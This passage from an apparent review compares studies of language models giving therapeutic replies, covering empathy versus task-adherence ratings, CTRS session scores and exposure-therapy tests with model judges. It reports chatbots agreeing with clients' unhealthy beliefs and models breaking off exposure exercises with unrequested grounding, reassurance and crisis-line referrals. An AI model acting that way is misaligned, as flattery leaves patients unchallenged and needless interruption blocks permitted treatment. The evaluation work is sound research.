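When GPT-4 Turbo identified the writer's appraisals without having the principles, its replies were warm (0.77 for empathy) but only partly did the assigned task (0.45 for alignment). In this condition, its reply to the person in therapy calls their anxiety a normal part of healing, suggests discussing it with the therapist, and adds that therapy is about progress rather than perfection. The assigned dimension was attention, but the reply does not address whether these memories deserve the person's attention now.

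Mistral 7B showed the reverse when it had both appraisals and principles and worked on one dimension at a time. Its alignment (0.63) was well above its level with a plain request, but its empathy (0.45) had not improved.

Empathy and alignment scores are not equivalent just because they share a scale, since psychologists may give top marks more readily for empathy. Comparing conditions on a single measure is safer. When GPT-4 Turbo had the principles as well as the appraisals, its alignment rose from 0.45 to 0.81 and its empathy rose slightly, so it could evidently have done the reappraisal without becoming less empathetic.

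More often, the principles raised both scores. Compared with a plain request, using the principles with repeated revision raised GPT-4 Turbo's alignment score from 3.88 to 7.81 and its empathy score from 3.31 to 3.88. Both scores also rose for the other two models. Across the study's 24 model averages, alignment and empathy have a correlation of about 0.69. If following the principles generally made replies colder, that correlation should be negative.

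These averages warrant caution because each covers only seven or eight replies. If both raters had given a single reply 1 for empathy instead of 5, the average would have dropped by about half a point. The significance tests also compare each condition with unguided revision, which had the lowest alignment for every model. The principles would look less impressive if compared with a plain request.

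The raters also scored alignment against principles that a model with a plain request had never been given. Such a model might sensibly have addressed the writer's guilt when the rating form covered control. The gain in alignment partly shows that models do better when they are given the scoring criteria. An operator who writes standing instructions wants that effect, but it is weak evidence about whether an uninstructed model can reappraise. The comparison is even less fair to the Reddit users, who were not trying to follow any principles.

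The averages also don't show how often individual replies scored well on one scale and poorly on the other. GPT-4 Turbo's 5.06 for alignment could come from eight replies that each scored about 5, or from four that scored 8 and four that scored 2. In the first case the model routinely does only part of the task, while in the second it does the task well half the time and otherwise leaves it out. An operator might fix the second problem by checking each reply and asking for another if the reappraisal is missing.

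### Why replies lost points

The psychologists also explained that they gave replies lower ratings for alignment when they offered no specific steps, made vague suggestions or missed the assigned goal. One reply offered a single sentence about the benefits of early intervention to a parent who was frightened because a paediatrician had referred their one-year-old for extra help.

A student asked whether the Delta variant of Covid-19 would ruin plans to see friends in August. The model advised the student to seek support from "close friends, family, or professionals", take a mental break and re-evaluate whether intervention was necessary. This advice repeats the principles for control in the model's instructions almost word for word.

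Another reply addressed someone who avoided their family for fear of getting angry. It offered several new ways to see the situation, suggesting that the family might be controlling out of love and that keeping away might be a sign of strength. It still lost points because the assigned dimension was attention and the reply did not discuss whether the situation was worth the person's attention.

Replies lost points for empathy when they didn't validate the writer's emotions, seemed blunt or distant, or ignored a specific concern. One person wrote that the cycle of lockdowns was breaking their will to live, and received a reply with five numbered guidelines. The reply said it was okay to feel overwhelmed, but the psychologist evidently didn't think this stock phrase was enough.

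Someone whose wife was pregnant wanted to find a group for new parents and was tired of poorly maintained websites. The reply gave a seven-step plan that included searching social media, and told the person to appreciate their progress after each step. It closely followed the principles for problem-focused coping, but a psychologist criticised its empathy because it ignored the person's frustration with searching online.

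Ignoring what the person wrote could therefore lower a reply's scores on both scales. This may be one reason the two scores rose together, since paying attention to the details makes advice more useful and makes the person feel heard. The raters may also have let a good impression on one scale influence their score on the other, as people often do.

Even the harm rating overlapped somewhat with empathy. One psychologist commented that a reply to a student with severe exam stress could be distressing because it lacked comforting words and validation. The psychologists found nothing harmful in about 98% of the models' replies, but rated the Reddit comments harmful 38.6% of the time. One commenter, for instance, recommended mixing coffee with CBD, a cannabis extract, for anxiety.

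### Reply length and GPT-4's ratings

The principles made replies longer, which gave them more room for both comfort and reappraisal. Zhan and colleagues measured length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. GPT-4 Turbo's replies averaged 81 tokens with a plain request and 150 with the principles and repeated revision. Llama 2's average rose from 166 to 322.

Length alone does not explain the gain in alignment, though. GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 120 tokens both when it identified appraisals with repeated revision, where alignment was 5.06, and when it followed the principles for one dimension at a time, where alignment was 7.31. Length does not fully explain empathy either. Llama 2's longest replies, at 335 tokens, averaged 3.25 for empathy, while its replies to a plain request were half as long and averaged 3.88.

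The researchers also had GPT-4 score the replies. Its rankings agreed with the psychologists' about as closely as the psychologists' agreed with each other. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and a psychologist was 0.508 for alignment and 0.444 for empathy, compared with 0.508 and 0.419 between two psychologists. But GPT-4's agreement with the psychologists was only 0.211 for alignment and 0.310 for empathy on Krippendorff's alpha, which also falls when one rater gives generally higher scores than another.

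GPT-4 rated replies written without guidance much higher than the psychologists did. It gave GPT-4 Turbo's replies 7.52 for alignment with a plain request and 8.36 with the principles and repeated revision, while the psychologists' scores for those conditions were almost four points apart. The comparison is not exact because GPT-4 scored many more replies, but a developer who relied on its scores could easily conclude that the principles had little benefit.

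When GPT-4 Turbo followed the principles for one dimension at a time, its empathy score fell from 3.94 to 3.45 with GPT-4 as the judge but rose from 3.31 to 3.81 with the psychologists as judges. A mistake in GPT-4's judging instructions may have contributed to this difference. As printed in the paper, the instructions set a scale of 1 to 5 for empathy but then define 10 as the most empathetic.

### Clinicians compare a model with therapists

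*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, 2026) describes a test closer to clinical work. It concerns internet-based CBT, in which patients work through exercises online and therapists send them written feedback. The patients were fictitious and had functional somatic disorder, a condition with persistent physical symptoms that other diagnoses do not explain better.

Four psychologists and a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, replied to the patients' messages. They worked from the same summary of the treatment programme and aimed for the same length. The model's prompt also included instructions to be professional, empathic and helpful. The psychologists took a median of 18 minutes per message. The researchers then selected five messages at random, and 54 clinicians rated both replies to each without being told who wrote them.

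| Average rating (1–5) | Model | Therapists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 |
| Protocol adherence | 4.13 | 4.13 |

The model's replies scored higher than the therapists' for empathy and the same for adherence. Length can't explain the difference, because the replies were almost equally long, with medians of 1,674 characters for the model and 1,587 for the therapists.

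Thirty of the clinicians wrote comments, which were less favourable. They described the model's replies as polished and empathetic but generic. Some found the empathy excessive and thought it led to advice that challenged the patient too little and could reinforce avoidance. The clinicians often praised the therapists for balancing empathy with direction and challenge, and for suggesting concrete changes in behaviour.

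Lamm offers two possible explanations for the contrast. One question per quality may be too crude to register such faults, and clinicians with a complaint may be more likely to leave a comment. The wording of the adherence question may also have contributed, since raters were asked whether "the information provided by the therapist" was in line with the treatment protocol. A gentle reply that never asks the patient to do anything difficult can meet this standard, because nothing in it contradicts the protocol. A question about whether the reply took the step the patient needed next might have revealed a difference between the model and the therapists.

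The comparison has other weaknesses. Clinicians correctly identified 79% of the therapists' replies and 63% of the model's, so their views about AI could have affected their ratings. A translator put the therapists' Danish replies into English, which may have made them less warm, while the model wrote directly in English. The comparison also used only five messages, which may have been easy for the model to answer.

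### Reassurance, questions and advice

In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025) looked at what chatbots do when they have no treatment to follow. They wrote two scenarios of five or six messages each. In one, a user is caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. In the other, a user describes depression and social anxiety, then suicidal thoughts. Seventeen licensed therapists and seven chatbots answered the messages. The chatbots, in the versions available in May 2024, included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the companion apps Replika and Pi.

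The researchers counted what each did over the two scenarios.

| Average count over both scenarios | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the user to say more | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Made a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Taught the user about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Reassured | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Affirmed something positive about the user | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Expressed sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

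All the differences were statistically reliable except the one for sympathy. However, the chatbots wrote 3.6 times as many words as the therapists, so they had more room for almost everything. They made about 2.5 times as many suggestions, which is fewer per word than the therapists made. They offered reassurance eight times as often, more than their extra length would account for. The difference in questions is the most striking, because the chatbots asked half as many despite writing far more.

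The therapists also read the conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika and commented as they went. They thought the chatbots were good at validating the user and reflecting feelings, but mainly complained that they then gave generic advice too soon, without finding out about the user's family, culture or relationship. One therapist compared this to a trainee so keen to help that they tell clients what to do. The same therapist pointed out that in some traditional families nobody argues with the father, so advice to reason with him would only show that the chatbot had not understood.

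When the user became suicidal, the therapists would have stopped exploring, asked directly about plans and means, and insisted on getting help. The chatbots had been directive until then, but now became tentative. Pi wrote "please don't do that", and only three of the seven chatbots gave an emergency phone number. The therapists ranked ChatGPT first in this scenario, although one of them had called it less validating and more robotic than the companion apps. It came last in the family scenario, but that difference could have been due to chance. The companion apps' warmth seems to have mattered less when there was a procedure to follow.

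Scholich and colleagues' therapists have a different idea of a good reply from Zhan and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues' principles call for specific guidelines, and their raters marked replies down for lacking practical steps. The therapists would mostly have asked questions first and let the user find a solution. The combined reply to the failed product launch ends by asking the user which part of the blame is theirs, so it might please the therapists but disappoint Zhan and colleagues' raters. An alignment score therefore depends on whose idea of the intervention the instructions describe.

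### Everything after the first reply

A rater who sees only one reply has to judge it as if it were the whole intervention. This favours replies that include everything at once, such as GPT-4 Turbo's paragraph to the person in therapy. In a conversation, a helper could first validate the person's worry and ask what the sessions have been like, then offer a reappraisal once the answer shows what needs reappraising. That first message would score poorly for alignment because it contains no reappraisal.

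A single reply also cannot show whether a chatbot returns to the exercise after the user changes the subject, whether it gives up the exercise when the user objects, or how a comforting phrase sounds the tenth time. Lamm notes that language models tend to perform much worse over several turns than in one, so good single replies may be a poor guide to later replies in a conversation.

Scholich and colleagues did use several messages, but they wrote all of the user's messages in advance. A therapist could ask how long the couple had been together, but the user's next message would be the same whatever the question. The therapists' questions therefore never produced the information that was supposed to improve their later advice.

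The raters in all three studies were also professionals reading messages meant for someone else. They could judge whether a reply ought to make a person feel understood or change their mind, but not whether it did. Nobody asked the Reddit users who wrote the posts in one study whether the replies had either effect, and the patients in the other two studies were fictional.

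## Expert ratings of whole sessions

Supervisors have rated whole therapy sessions for decades, and researchers who test chatbots have adopted their scales. The best-known scale adds scores for warmth, structure and technique into one total, so two sessions with the same total can be very different.

### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) has 11 items, each worth up to 6 points, for a maximum of 66. *TherapyGym* reprints short definitions from the Beck Institute, a CBT training centre in Pennsylvania. *An evaluation of the effect of an educational intervention*, a trial of training for Australian social workers, gives the points for each half of the scale.

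| Half of the scale | Item | What the therapist should do |
|---|---|---|
| General therapeutic skills (36 points) | Agenda | Agree on specific problems to work on |
| | Feedback | Check how the patient is taking the session, and respond |
| | Understanding | Listen and show empathy |
| | Interpersonal effectiveness | Be warm, genuine, confident and professional |
| | Collaboration | Get the patient to take an active part |
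| | Pacing | Use the time well, at a speed that suits the patient |
| CBT-specific skills (30 points) | Guided discovery | Ask questions that let patients reach their own conclusions |
| | Key thoughts and behaviours | Find the ones that matter most to the problem |
| | Strategy for change | Choose suitable CBT techniques |
| | Application of techniques | Use them skilfully |
| | Homework | Set a CBT exercise for the coming week |

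Only two of the six general items, understanding and interpersonal effectiveness, come close to measuring expressed empathy. Agenda and pacing are about structure, so a chatbot can score points for "general" skills by announcing a plan and keeping to it, even if it sounds cold. *The Structure of Competence* (Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues, 2020) found that ratings of the same therapist's sessions varied along three dimensions: session structure, CBT technique and relationship skills. When different therapists were compared, those who scored well on one item tended to score well on the rest.

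CBT trials conventionally treat 40 points as the threshold for competence, according to *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*. The Australian trial used 39. The threshold applies to the total score, with no minimum for either the general or the CBT subtotal. A therapist rated 5 ("very good") on all six general items and 2 ("mediocre") on all five CBT items therefore passes, with 30 plus 10 points.

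Like Zhan and colleagues' alignment score, the scale combines adherence and competence in one score. Blackburn, James and colleagues (2001), in *Cognitive Therapy Scale*, state this explicitly about their revised British version, where 0 means the therapist did not do what the item describes and 6 means they did it with very high skill.

In *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual*, Young and Beck (1980) warn that the most serious problem they had seen was a "halo effect", in which raters mark every item up if they think the therapist is good and down if they think the session is bad. A chatbot's fluent, kind opening might similarly raise its scores for technique.

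### Sixty-five students and a chatbot

Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, used the scale to rate live sessions. They recruited 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as nerves about presentations, occasional worrying or perfectionism. Each student had one 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot, and the sessions averaged 49 messages.

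*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a chatbot guided by a second model. The second model tracked the conversation and the time, and prompted the chatbot to move from making contact to working out the problem, then to an intervention, and finally to a polite close. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts.

The chatbot reached the 40-point threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. Herbener and colleagues pooled 18 earlier studies in which raters had scored human practitioners on the same scale. The human average was 40.3 points, against an adjusted 38.1 for the chatbot. If human scores were spread evenly around their average, nearly half of the human sessions would also fall below the threshold.

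The researchers expressed the gap as *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores spread). By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Negative values mean the chatbot scored lower than the humans.

| Human studies in the comparison | Number of studies | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 | −0.296 | .020 |
| High quality | 6 | −0.083 | .506 |
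| Medium quality | 5 | +0.516 | below .001 |

The chatbot was reliably worse than humans overall, but it was better than the humans in the middling studies and not detectably different from those in the six best studies. In the remaining six, humans must have scored far above the chatbot to pull the overall figure below zero. The comparison therefore depends heavily on which human studies one trusts. The best studies are the natural choice, but finding no difference across six studies does not establish that none exists.

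The chatbot scored higher than human practitioners on the half of the scale that covers general skills, such as communicating empathy, validating feelings and working with the student. It scored lower on the half that covers CBT-specific skills, because it had trouble identifying key beliefs, guiding students to their own discoveries and fitting the intervention to the particular student.

The design may partly explain this pattern. The second model determined when to start the intervention, but the chatbot still had to identify which of a student's many remarks held the belief worth testing. In the terms used for therapists, such chatbots are better at adherence than competence. Arthur Herbener, the study's first author, told Dolan that they show promise in adhering to the protocol but may have difficulty adapting to different individuals.

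There are reasons to doubt the advantage in general skills. The raters knew they were scoring a chatbot, which could have made them stricter or more easily impressed. They worked from text, although the scale was designed for recordings, in which a rater can hear a therapist's tone and see their posture. The human therapists' scores came from different raters and involved different patients. Raters using the CTRS are supposed to allow for how difficult the patient seems, but it is hard to know how they do this for a perfectionist student compared with someone who has been depressed for ten years.

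Herbener also doubts that existing scales are enough for chatbots, because they were not designed with sycophancy in mind. A chatbot that agrees with everything the student says may seem understanding and collaborative to a rater. Its failure to challenge a belief should lower its score in the other half of the scale, but a high total could hide that.

### Peers who drifted and a model that lectured

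*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024; final version October 2026) reports almost the opposite. In its comparison, the humans were warm but wandered off the subject, while the model kept to CBT but seemed cold.

The humans were peer counsellors on a text-only support platform. They were trained from a CBT manual but were not clinicians. Over 18 months, seven of them wrote and revised instructions for a series of OpenAI models, ending with GPT-4, to make them follow the same manual. The seven tested the models in 110 sessions as clients with real troubles of their own, and met weekly to discuss what had gone wrong.

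The researchers then took 27 sessions between human counsellors and clients, which the clients had agreed to make public. Two of them picked out each client's main messages and answered each of the model's questions with the message that fit best. This gave 27 pairs of sessions with the same client and different counsellors. Three licensed clinical psychologists rated all 54 sessions and wrote comments, without being told which counsellor was human.

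The psychologists liked how the peer counsellors learned about clients' circumstances. One counsellor asked a client whether his panic attacks were new, and worked out that he had recently become a father and felt pressure from what his culture expected of fathers. Given the same messages, the model did not follow up on the client's mention of a child. Another counsellor told a client that her own husband came from a culture where men were expected to provide. Small acknowledgements such as "Oh wow...3 years?" also helped clients feel heard.

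The same habits caused problems elsewhere. The peer counsellors struggled to set an agenda, chatted, and tried to address too many thoughts at once. One assumed that the client's problems were exactly like the counsellor's own. In the worst case, a counsellor treated self-harm as a common response to stress, and a psychologist thought the counsellor had put connecting with the client ahead of the client's needs.

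The model set a clear agenda, explained CBT well and stayed on the subject. But it gave long explanations, and it named the client's thinking error and supplied the solution itself, where a skilled therapist would have asked questions. One psychologist compared it to a trainee who has to "paint by numbers" before learning to work freely. When a client mentioned depression or self-harm, the model ended the session abruptly without giving a crisis line.

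The psychologists complained that the model was too cold and that it kept agreeing with unhealthy beliefs, which the peers did less often. A model can evidently be formulaic and sycophantic in the same session. It repeated that a feeling was understandable without challenging the belief behind it, so more validation would not have helped these clients.

The final paper gives no CTRS scores, though an earlier version did. It leaves their analysis to future studies with live conversations, because sessions built from old client messages cannot reproduce the give and take of a real one. That is the right decision, though it leaves readers without a measure of how large the differences were. In the earlier version, the psychologists agreed reasonably well about most items but hardly at all about the peers' interpersonal effectiveness (0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement). They sometimes saw small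 talk as a way to build trust and sometimes as a waste of the session.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Herbener and colleagues | Iftikhar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 65 students, live | Messages from 27 earlier sessions |
| Humans compared | Practitioners in 18 other studies | Peer counsellors with the same clients |
| How the model kept to CBT | A second model steered the phases | One long set of instructions, with no persona |
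| Raters | Graduate students who knew it was a chatbot | Psychologists who were not told |
| Where the model did well | Empathy, validation, collaboration | Agenda, focus, explaining CBT |
| Where it did badly | Key beliefs, guided discovery, adapting to the person | Collaboration, guided discovery, adapting to the person |

The two studies' findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. In both, the model got through the stages of a session but was poor at guided discovery and at fitting the method to the person. When Iftikhar and colleagues write that the model adhered to CBT, they mostly mean that it followed the structure and explained the concepts. Herbener and colleagues' low marks for specific skills concern how well the chatbot used the techniques. A model that explains thinking errors in four paragraphs and then tells the client which one they have made does well on structure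 and explanation but badly on technique.

The studies do differ on warmth and collaboration, partly because of the instructions given to the models. The peer counsellors considered giving the model a persona but decided against it, partly because they thought it would be unethical to automate some of what a human brings. The coldness the psychologists noticed was therefore partly a result of that choice, and is weak evidence of how warm the same model could have been.

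The clients' messages were also fixed, so clients could not interrupt the model, object or ask it to slow down. They had no reply if it asked something the human counsellor had not, and a client who had been answering a human's short questions would seem passive beside the model's long explanations. Scholich and colleagues' prewritten scenarios had the same problem, but it affected their therapists too, and here it affected only the model. The public sessions may also have made the peers look better than usual, since clients gave permission after the session, and people are probably more willing to share a conversation that went well.

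The choice of human comparator matters as much. A model looks more organised beside peers who forget to set an agenda than beside an experienced clinician. *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (Psychiatric News, 2025) summarises an older comparison of ChatGPT-3.5 with a psychiatrist experienced in CBT. Each held a 45-minute text session with someone playing a patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees then rated the two transcripts on the CTRS without knowing that one came from a machine.

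This time the human scored higher on structure. More than half of the raters thought the psychiatrist had set an agenda that addressed the patient's problems, against 28% for ChatGPT. Overall, 43% rated the psychiatrist as very skilful, against 16% for ChatGPT. Raters found ChatGPT's empathy generic, and 36% thought the psychiatrist had understood the patient's inner reality, against 19% for ChatGPT. An earlier conference summary, the American Psychiatric Association's *New Research* (2025), had described the two as similar on that last point. All 75 raters read the same two sessions, so the result could reflect one unusually good or bad session, and the model was obsolete by the time the study came out. The study is of interest now mainly because it shows that a model's best item in one comparison can be among its worst when the model is compared with a different human.

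### Deceptive empathy

Iftikhar and colleagues object to fixing the coldness by making a chatbot sound more human. They use the term "deceptive empathy" for replies so humanlike that users may come to expect genuine human care, such as "I see you", "I hear you" and "I understand". One of the psychologists argued that a model cannot talk about itself without deceiving the client, because it has no self to refer to. The researchers doubt that it can truthfully say even "I'm sorry that happened", and they fear that people in distress will start to depend on the appearance of acceptance.

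The objection applies to some warm sentences much more than to others. "I went through a breakup last year" is false when a chatbot says it. "My heart aches for you" claims a feeling that nobody can confirm, and "I understand" could mean anything from knowing what grief is like to having read the message. But "losing the client after all that work is a lot to take in" describes the user's situation, so it is as true from a chatbot as from a friend.

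A chatbot can usually validate a user's feelings without making claims about itself, and the message in Kuo and colleagues' laboratory study made none. In the missed-launch example, the purely comforting reply began "I'm so sorry", while the reply that also invited reappraisal told the user that it made sense to feel awful and didn't mention the chatbot's feelings. Operators can ask for wording like the second reply's without giving the chatbot a persona with a past.

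A chatbot could also do much of what the psychologists admired in the peers under this restriction. It cannot honestly mention a husband, but it can ask whether the panic attacks are new, what the client's family expects, or what the client is trying to move towards. One of the psychologists thought that a model with the right training could probably manage some small talk as well. The model failed to explore the client's situation when it did not ask about the child, and claiming to have feelings would not have made up for that.

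This answers the charge of lying better than the worry about dependence. A lonely user may infer from a warm tone that somebody cares, even if every sentence is true. Iftikhar and colleagues relied on experts and did not ask clients how they took such phrases, so the evidence does not establish how often this happens. Herbener similarly questions whether kind words from a chatbot have the same clinical effect once clients know their source.

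### A fidelity scale for one treatment

The CTRS covers CBT in general, but *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) used a scale made for a single treatment, behavioural activation. This treatment helps depressed people plan and carry out activities likely to lift their mood, because withdrawing from life tends to lower it further. The Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale has 14 items, scored from 0 to 6, with 3 as satisfactory. The items include assessing mood and planning activities, so a session could hardly score well on general style alone. Fairburn and Cooper had complained that this was possible on the standard CBT scales.

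The chatbot, built on GPT-4o, held single sessions in German for people aged 14 to 29. Its instructions divided the session into seven phases, from an introduction, through finding and planning activities, to a closing. The instructions also gave it an empathetic, encouraging and humorous persona and limited each message to 30 words. In early tests the researchers had allowed more flexible conversation, but the chatbot followed the protocol less closely and its replies became inconsistent, so they made it go through the phases in order.

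GPT-4o also played the users in 48 simulated sessions, using case descriptions that varied in severity of depression, openness to suggestions and other traits. Ten clinicians, eight of them still in training, rated the transcripts, with one clinician rating each session.

| What the clinicians rated | Average (0–6) |
|---|---|
| **Delivery of the treatment, all 14 items** | 4.03 |
| Assessing mood | 5.42 |
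| Planning activities | 4.98 |
| Encouraging users to track activities and mood | 3.02 |
| Explaining positive reinforcement | 2.92 |
| **Other qualities** | |
| Safety of messages | 5.90 |
| Clarity of messages | 5.56 |
| Validation and empathy | 4.81 |
| Natural flow of conversation | 4.25 |
| Rapport | 4.12 |

The chatbot's average score was satisfactory or better on 13 of the 14 items. The exception was explaining positive reinforcement, the idea that people repeat what they find rewarding. The chatbot did best when the instructions set a definite goal, such as asking about mood or filling in a plan, and less well when it had to judge what the user offered. In one session it accepted an evening nap as an activity without asking whether a nap was a good idea for that person.

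Giving the chatbot a persona did not make it especially pleasant to talk to. Clinicians thought some of its validation was brief or generic and some of its enthusiasm exaggerated. The word limit kept it from lecturing as Iftikhar and colleagues' model had, but may also have left little room to acknowledge a feeling before asking the next question.

The researchers searched the transcripts for stopping criteria and concluded that the chatbot had completed all seven phases in every session. The criteria included markers that the chatbot itself wrote as it moved between phases, which record progress through the script but not the quality of the work. Two sessions contained little work. One user kept asking for general advice about motivation, stress and social skills, and the other met each suggestion with "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered every question and never got back to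 planning activities, which resembles therapist drift. The markers did not reveal this problem, but the clinicians scored both sessions low across the items.

Other features of the study make its scores hard to apply to real patients. No human therapist delivered the same protocol for comparison. When another therapist re-rated 18 of the sessions, agreement on the average score was only moderate (0.55, where 1 is perfect). The safety score was nearly perfect, but the chatbot never had to follow its emergency instructions because no user spoke openly of suicide, even though some case descriptions included suicidal thoughts.

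Clinicians also found the users too easy, rating their difficulty at 1.23 out of 6. They criticised how readily the users went along with the chatbot, especially when it asked them to name activities they enjoyed. One clinician pointed out that real patients usually begin by saying they don't know any.

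## Tests with scripted patients and model judges

The simulated users in Kuhlmeier and colleagues' study rarely gave the chatbot trouble. Researchers can also script the hardest moments of a treatment, when comforting the patient and continuing the treatment require different replies. Model judges, which are language models that score another model's output, can then rate thousands of replies. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, April 2026) used both methods to test four models on exposure therapy. The models nearly always acknowledged the patient's distress, but most of them often interrupted the exposure exercise.

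### Why soothing can defeat exposure

Prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, includes imaginal exposure, in which patients revisit the traumatic memory aloud. According to *Synergizing strengths of four trauma-focused treatments in a highly intensive integrated program*, they close their eyes, speak in the present tense as if the event were happening now, and describe in detail the parts they usually avoid.

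One scripted patient is reliving a car accident. The car has stopped spinning and faces oncoming traffic, and the patient is shaking and can't answer someone shouting to ask if they are okay. The patient's distress is at 8, presumably out of 10. Under the protocol, the reply should only ask for a new distress rating. Qwen 3.5 instead told the patient they were safe in the room and asked them to take a slow breath through the nose. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told them to notice their feet on the floor, said they were no longer in the car, and suggested emergency services or a crisis line if they couldn't keep themselves safe.

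Exposure for obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) is meant to teach patients that they can bear the distress, so the reassurance many people would give a frightened friend can work against it. In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) explain that patients learn from the gap between what they predicted and what happens, and that they have to bear the uncertainty long enough to notice that gap. If the fear fades just after a helper says "you are safe", the patient may credit the helper and still believe that they couldn't have coped alone.

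Patients can be highly distressed even when the exercise is going as it should. In *Graduated exposure to traumatic events decreases distress during prolonged exposure therapy*, patients doing standard imaginal exposure reported an average peak distress of 88 out of 100. *Comparison of Prolonged Exposure vs Cognitive Processing Therapy*, a trial with US veterans, lists controlled breathing as a component of prolonged exposure. The objection is to using it to calm the patient while they are recounting the memory.

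BN and colleagues call such soothing "contraindicated", a stronger claim than the direct evidence supports. Zaboski and colleagues note that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens this kind of learning. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD*, a review of 29 studies, found preliminary support for having young patients drop the habits they use to feel safe, but no study had replicated any of the significant results with the same method. In *Making Sense of Non-Response*, an interview study about exposure for OCD, one patient recalled not being afraid because the therapist provided safety. The researchers suspect such support may have left some patients less able to bear distress without it.

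### Four models and 250 moments in therapy

The patients' words came from a dataset of 3,000 therapy conversations introduced in *Thousand Voices of Trauma* (BN, Sherrill and colleagues, 2025). Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote both sides of each conversation. For the new test, GPT-5.4 sorted 250 of the patients' turns by severity. It labelled 12 as routine, 57 as distress, 175 as "crisis-adjacent" and 6 as imminent risk, a level meant for acute suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

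Each of the four models replied to every turn. Three model judges (Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) saw each reply beside a reference reply that followed the protocol, and scored six qualities from 0 to 1. Three of these bear most directly on empathy and task adherence:

- **Acknowledgement**: whether the reply recognised and validated the patient's distress.
- **Therapeutic appropriateness**: whether it was in line with what a therapist following the protocol would provide.
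- **Protocol fidelity**: whether it adhered to the current phase of the treatment, which is close to task adherence.

The table gives the average scores at the routine, crisis-adjacent and imminent-risk levels, in that order.

| Model | Acknowledgement | Therapeutic appropriateness | Protocol fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.94 / 0.90 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.57 / 0.11 |
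| Qwen 3.5 122B | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 0.61 / 0.33 | 0.53 / 0.36 / 0.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.83 / 0.62 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.34 / 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 / 0.90 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.48 / 0.22 | 0.39 / 0.23 / 0.06 |

BN and colleagues call the drop at imminent risk a "crisis cliff". But each score at that level averages only 18 verdicts, from three judges on six turns, so changing one verdict would move it by about 0.06. Another table in the paper also lists Sonnet's appropriateness score at this level as 0.33, not 0.72. The 175 crisis-adjacent turns are much better evidence. On these turns, Qwen and Gemini acknowledged the patient's distress every time but scored only about a third of the possible points for fidelity, which an empathy rating alone would not have shown.

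The judges' most common complaint was about grounding, which means turning patients' attention from the memory to their breathing or surroundings. They flagged it 474 times in replies by Qwen, Gemini and GPT-OSS. They also flagged 274 cases in which a model brought up crisis lines or emergency services during an exercise, 139 of them by Gemini and only 2 by Sonnet. In 49 cases, Gemini treated a memory as a live emergency. It told a patient who was remembering a hostage situation to follow the authorities' instructions and, if possible, get away. (These are counts of judges' flags, so a single bad reply could add up to three.)

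Sonnet scored best but didn't follow the protocol closely either. In its reply about the car accident, it told the patient that their reaction made sense and that it was "right here with you". The judges gave the reply full marks for appropriateness, although it didn't ask for a distress rating. About 34% of Sonnet's replies contained "you are safe", which BN and colleagues consider a protocol violation, yet Sonnet averaged 0.91 for appropriateness. The judges mostly seem to have rewarded Sonnet for supporting patients without pulling them out of the memory. Some validation may therefore be compatible with exposure, even where a strict protocol would have the therapist say less.

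### What the models knew about the exercise

A model can only follow a protocol if its input indicates which one applies. The paper does not report what instructions the models had for the exposure turns, or whether their input identified the treatment as prolonged exposure and specified which phase had begun. Qwen's reply that the patient was safe "in this room with me" suggests that its input contained some sign of a therapy session. But that input may not have indicated that the therapist wanted the patient to stay distressed for a while.

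The exposure scores are therefore best read as a measure of these models' default behavior. That is useful because patients may well turn to a general chatbot without explaining their treatment. But the scores do not show how the models would behave if an operator told them to keep the patient in the memory, ask for ratings and save comfort for afterwards.

The reference replies are also an uncertain standard. Seven therapists who reviewed two sessions from the dataset rated the patients as engaged and detailed, but criticised the scripted therapist for repeating "take a deep breath", which resembles the soothing that the judges later penalised. Three of the seven rated the sessions "not appropriate". *How Real Are Synthetic Therapy Conversations?* (2025), an earlier paper by BN and colleagues, compared 200 real and 200 synthetic conversations. The two kinds were about equally easy to read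 but differed in how often and when the therapist checked on distress. The protocol's reply to the car accident is only a distress check, so a real therapist might have made it at a different moment.

### The same models with a stated task

The second part of the study used 146 CBT exercises that therapists had selected. Each gave a client's situation and an unhelpful thought, and the model had to challenge the thought and offer a more balanced one. This time the paper reports the instructions, which told the models to stay in the role of therapist, use guiding questions, and leave out crisis resources unless the client was in imminent danger.

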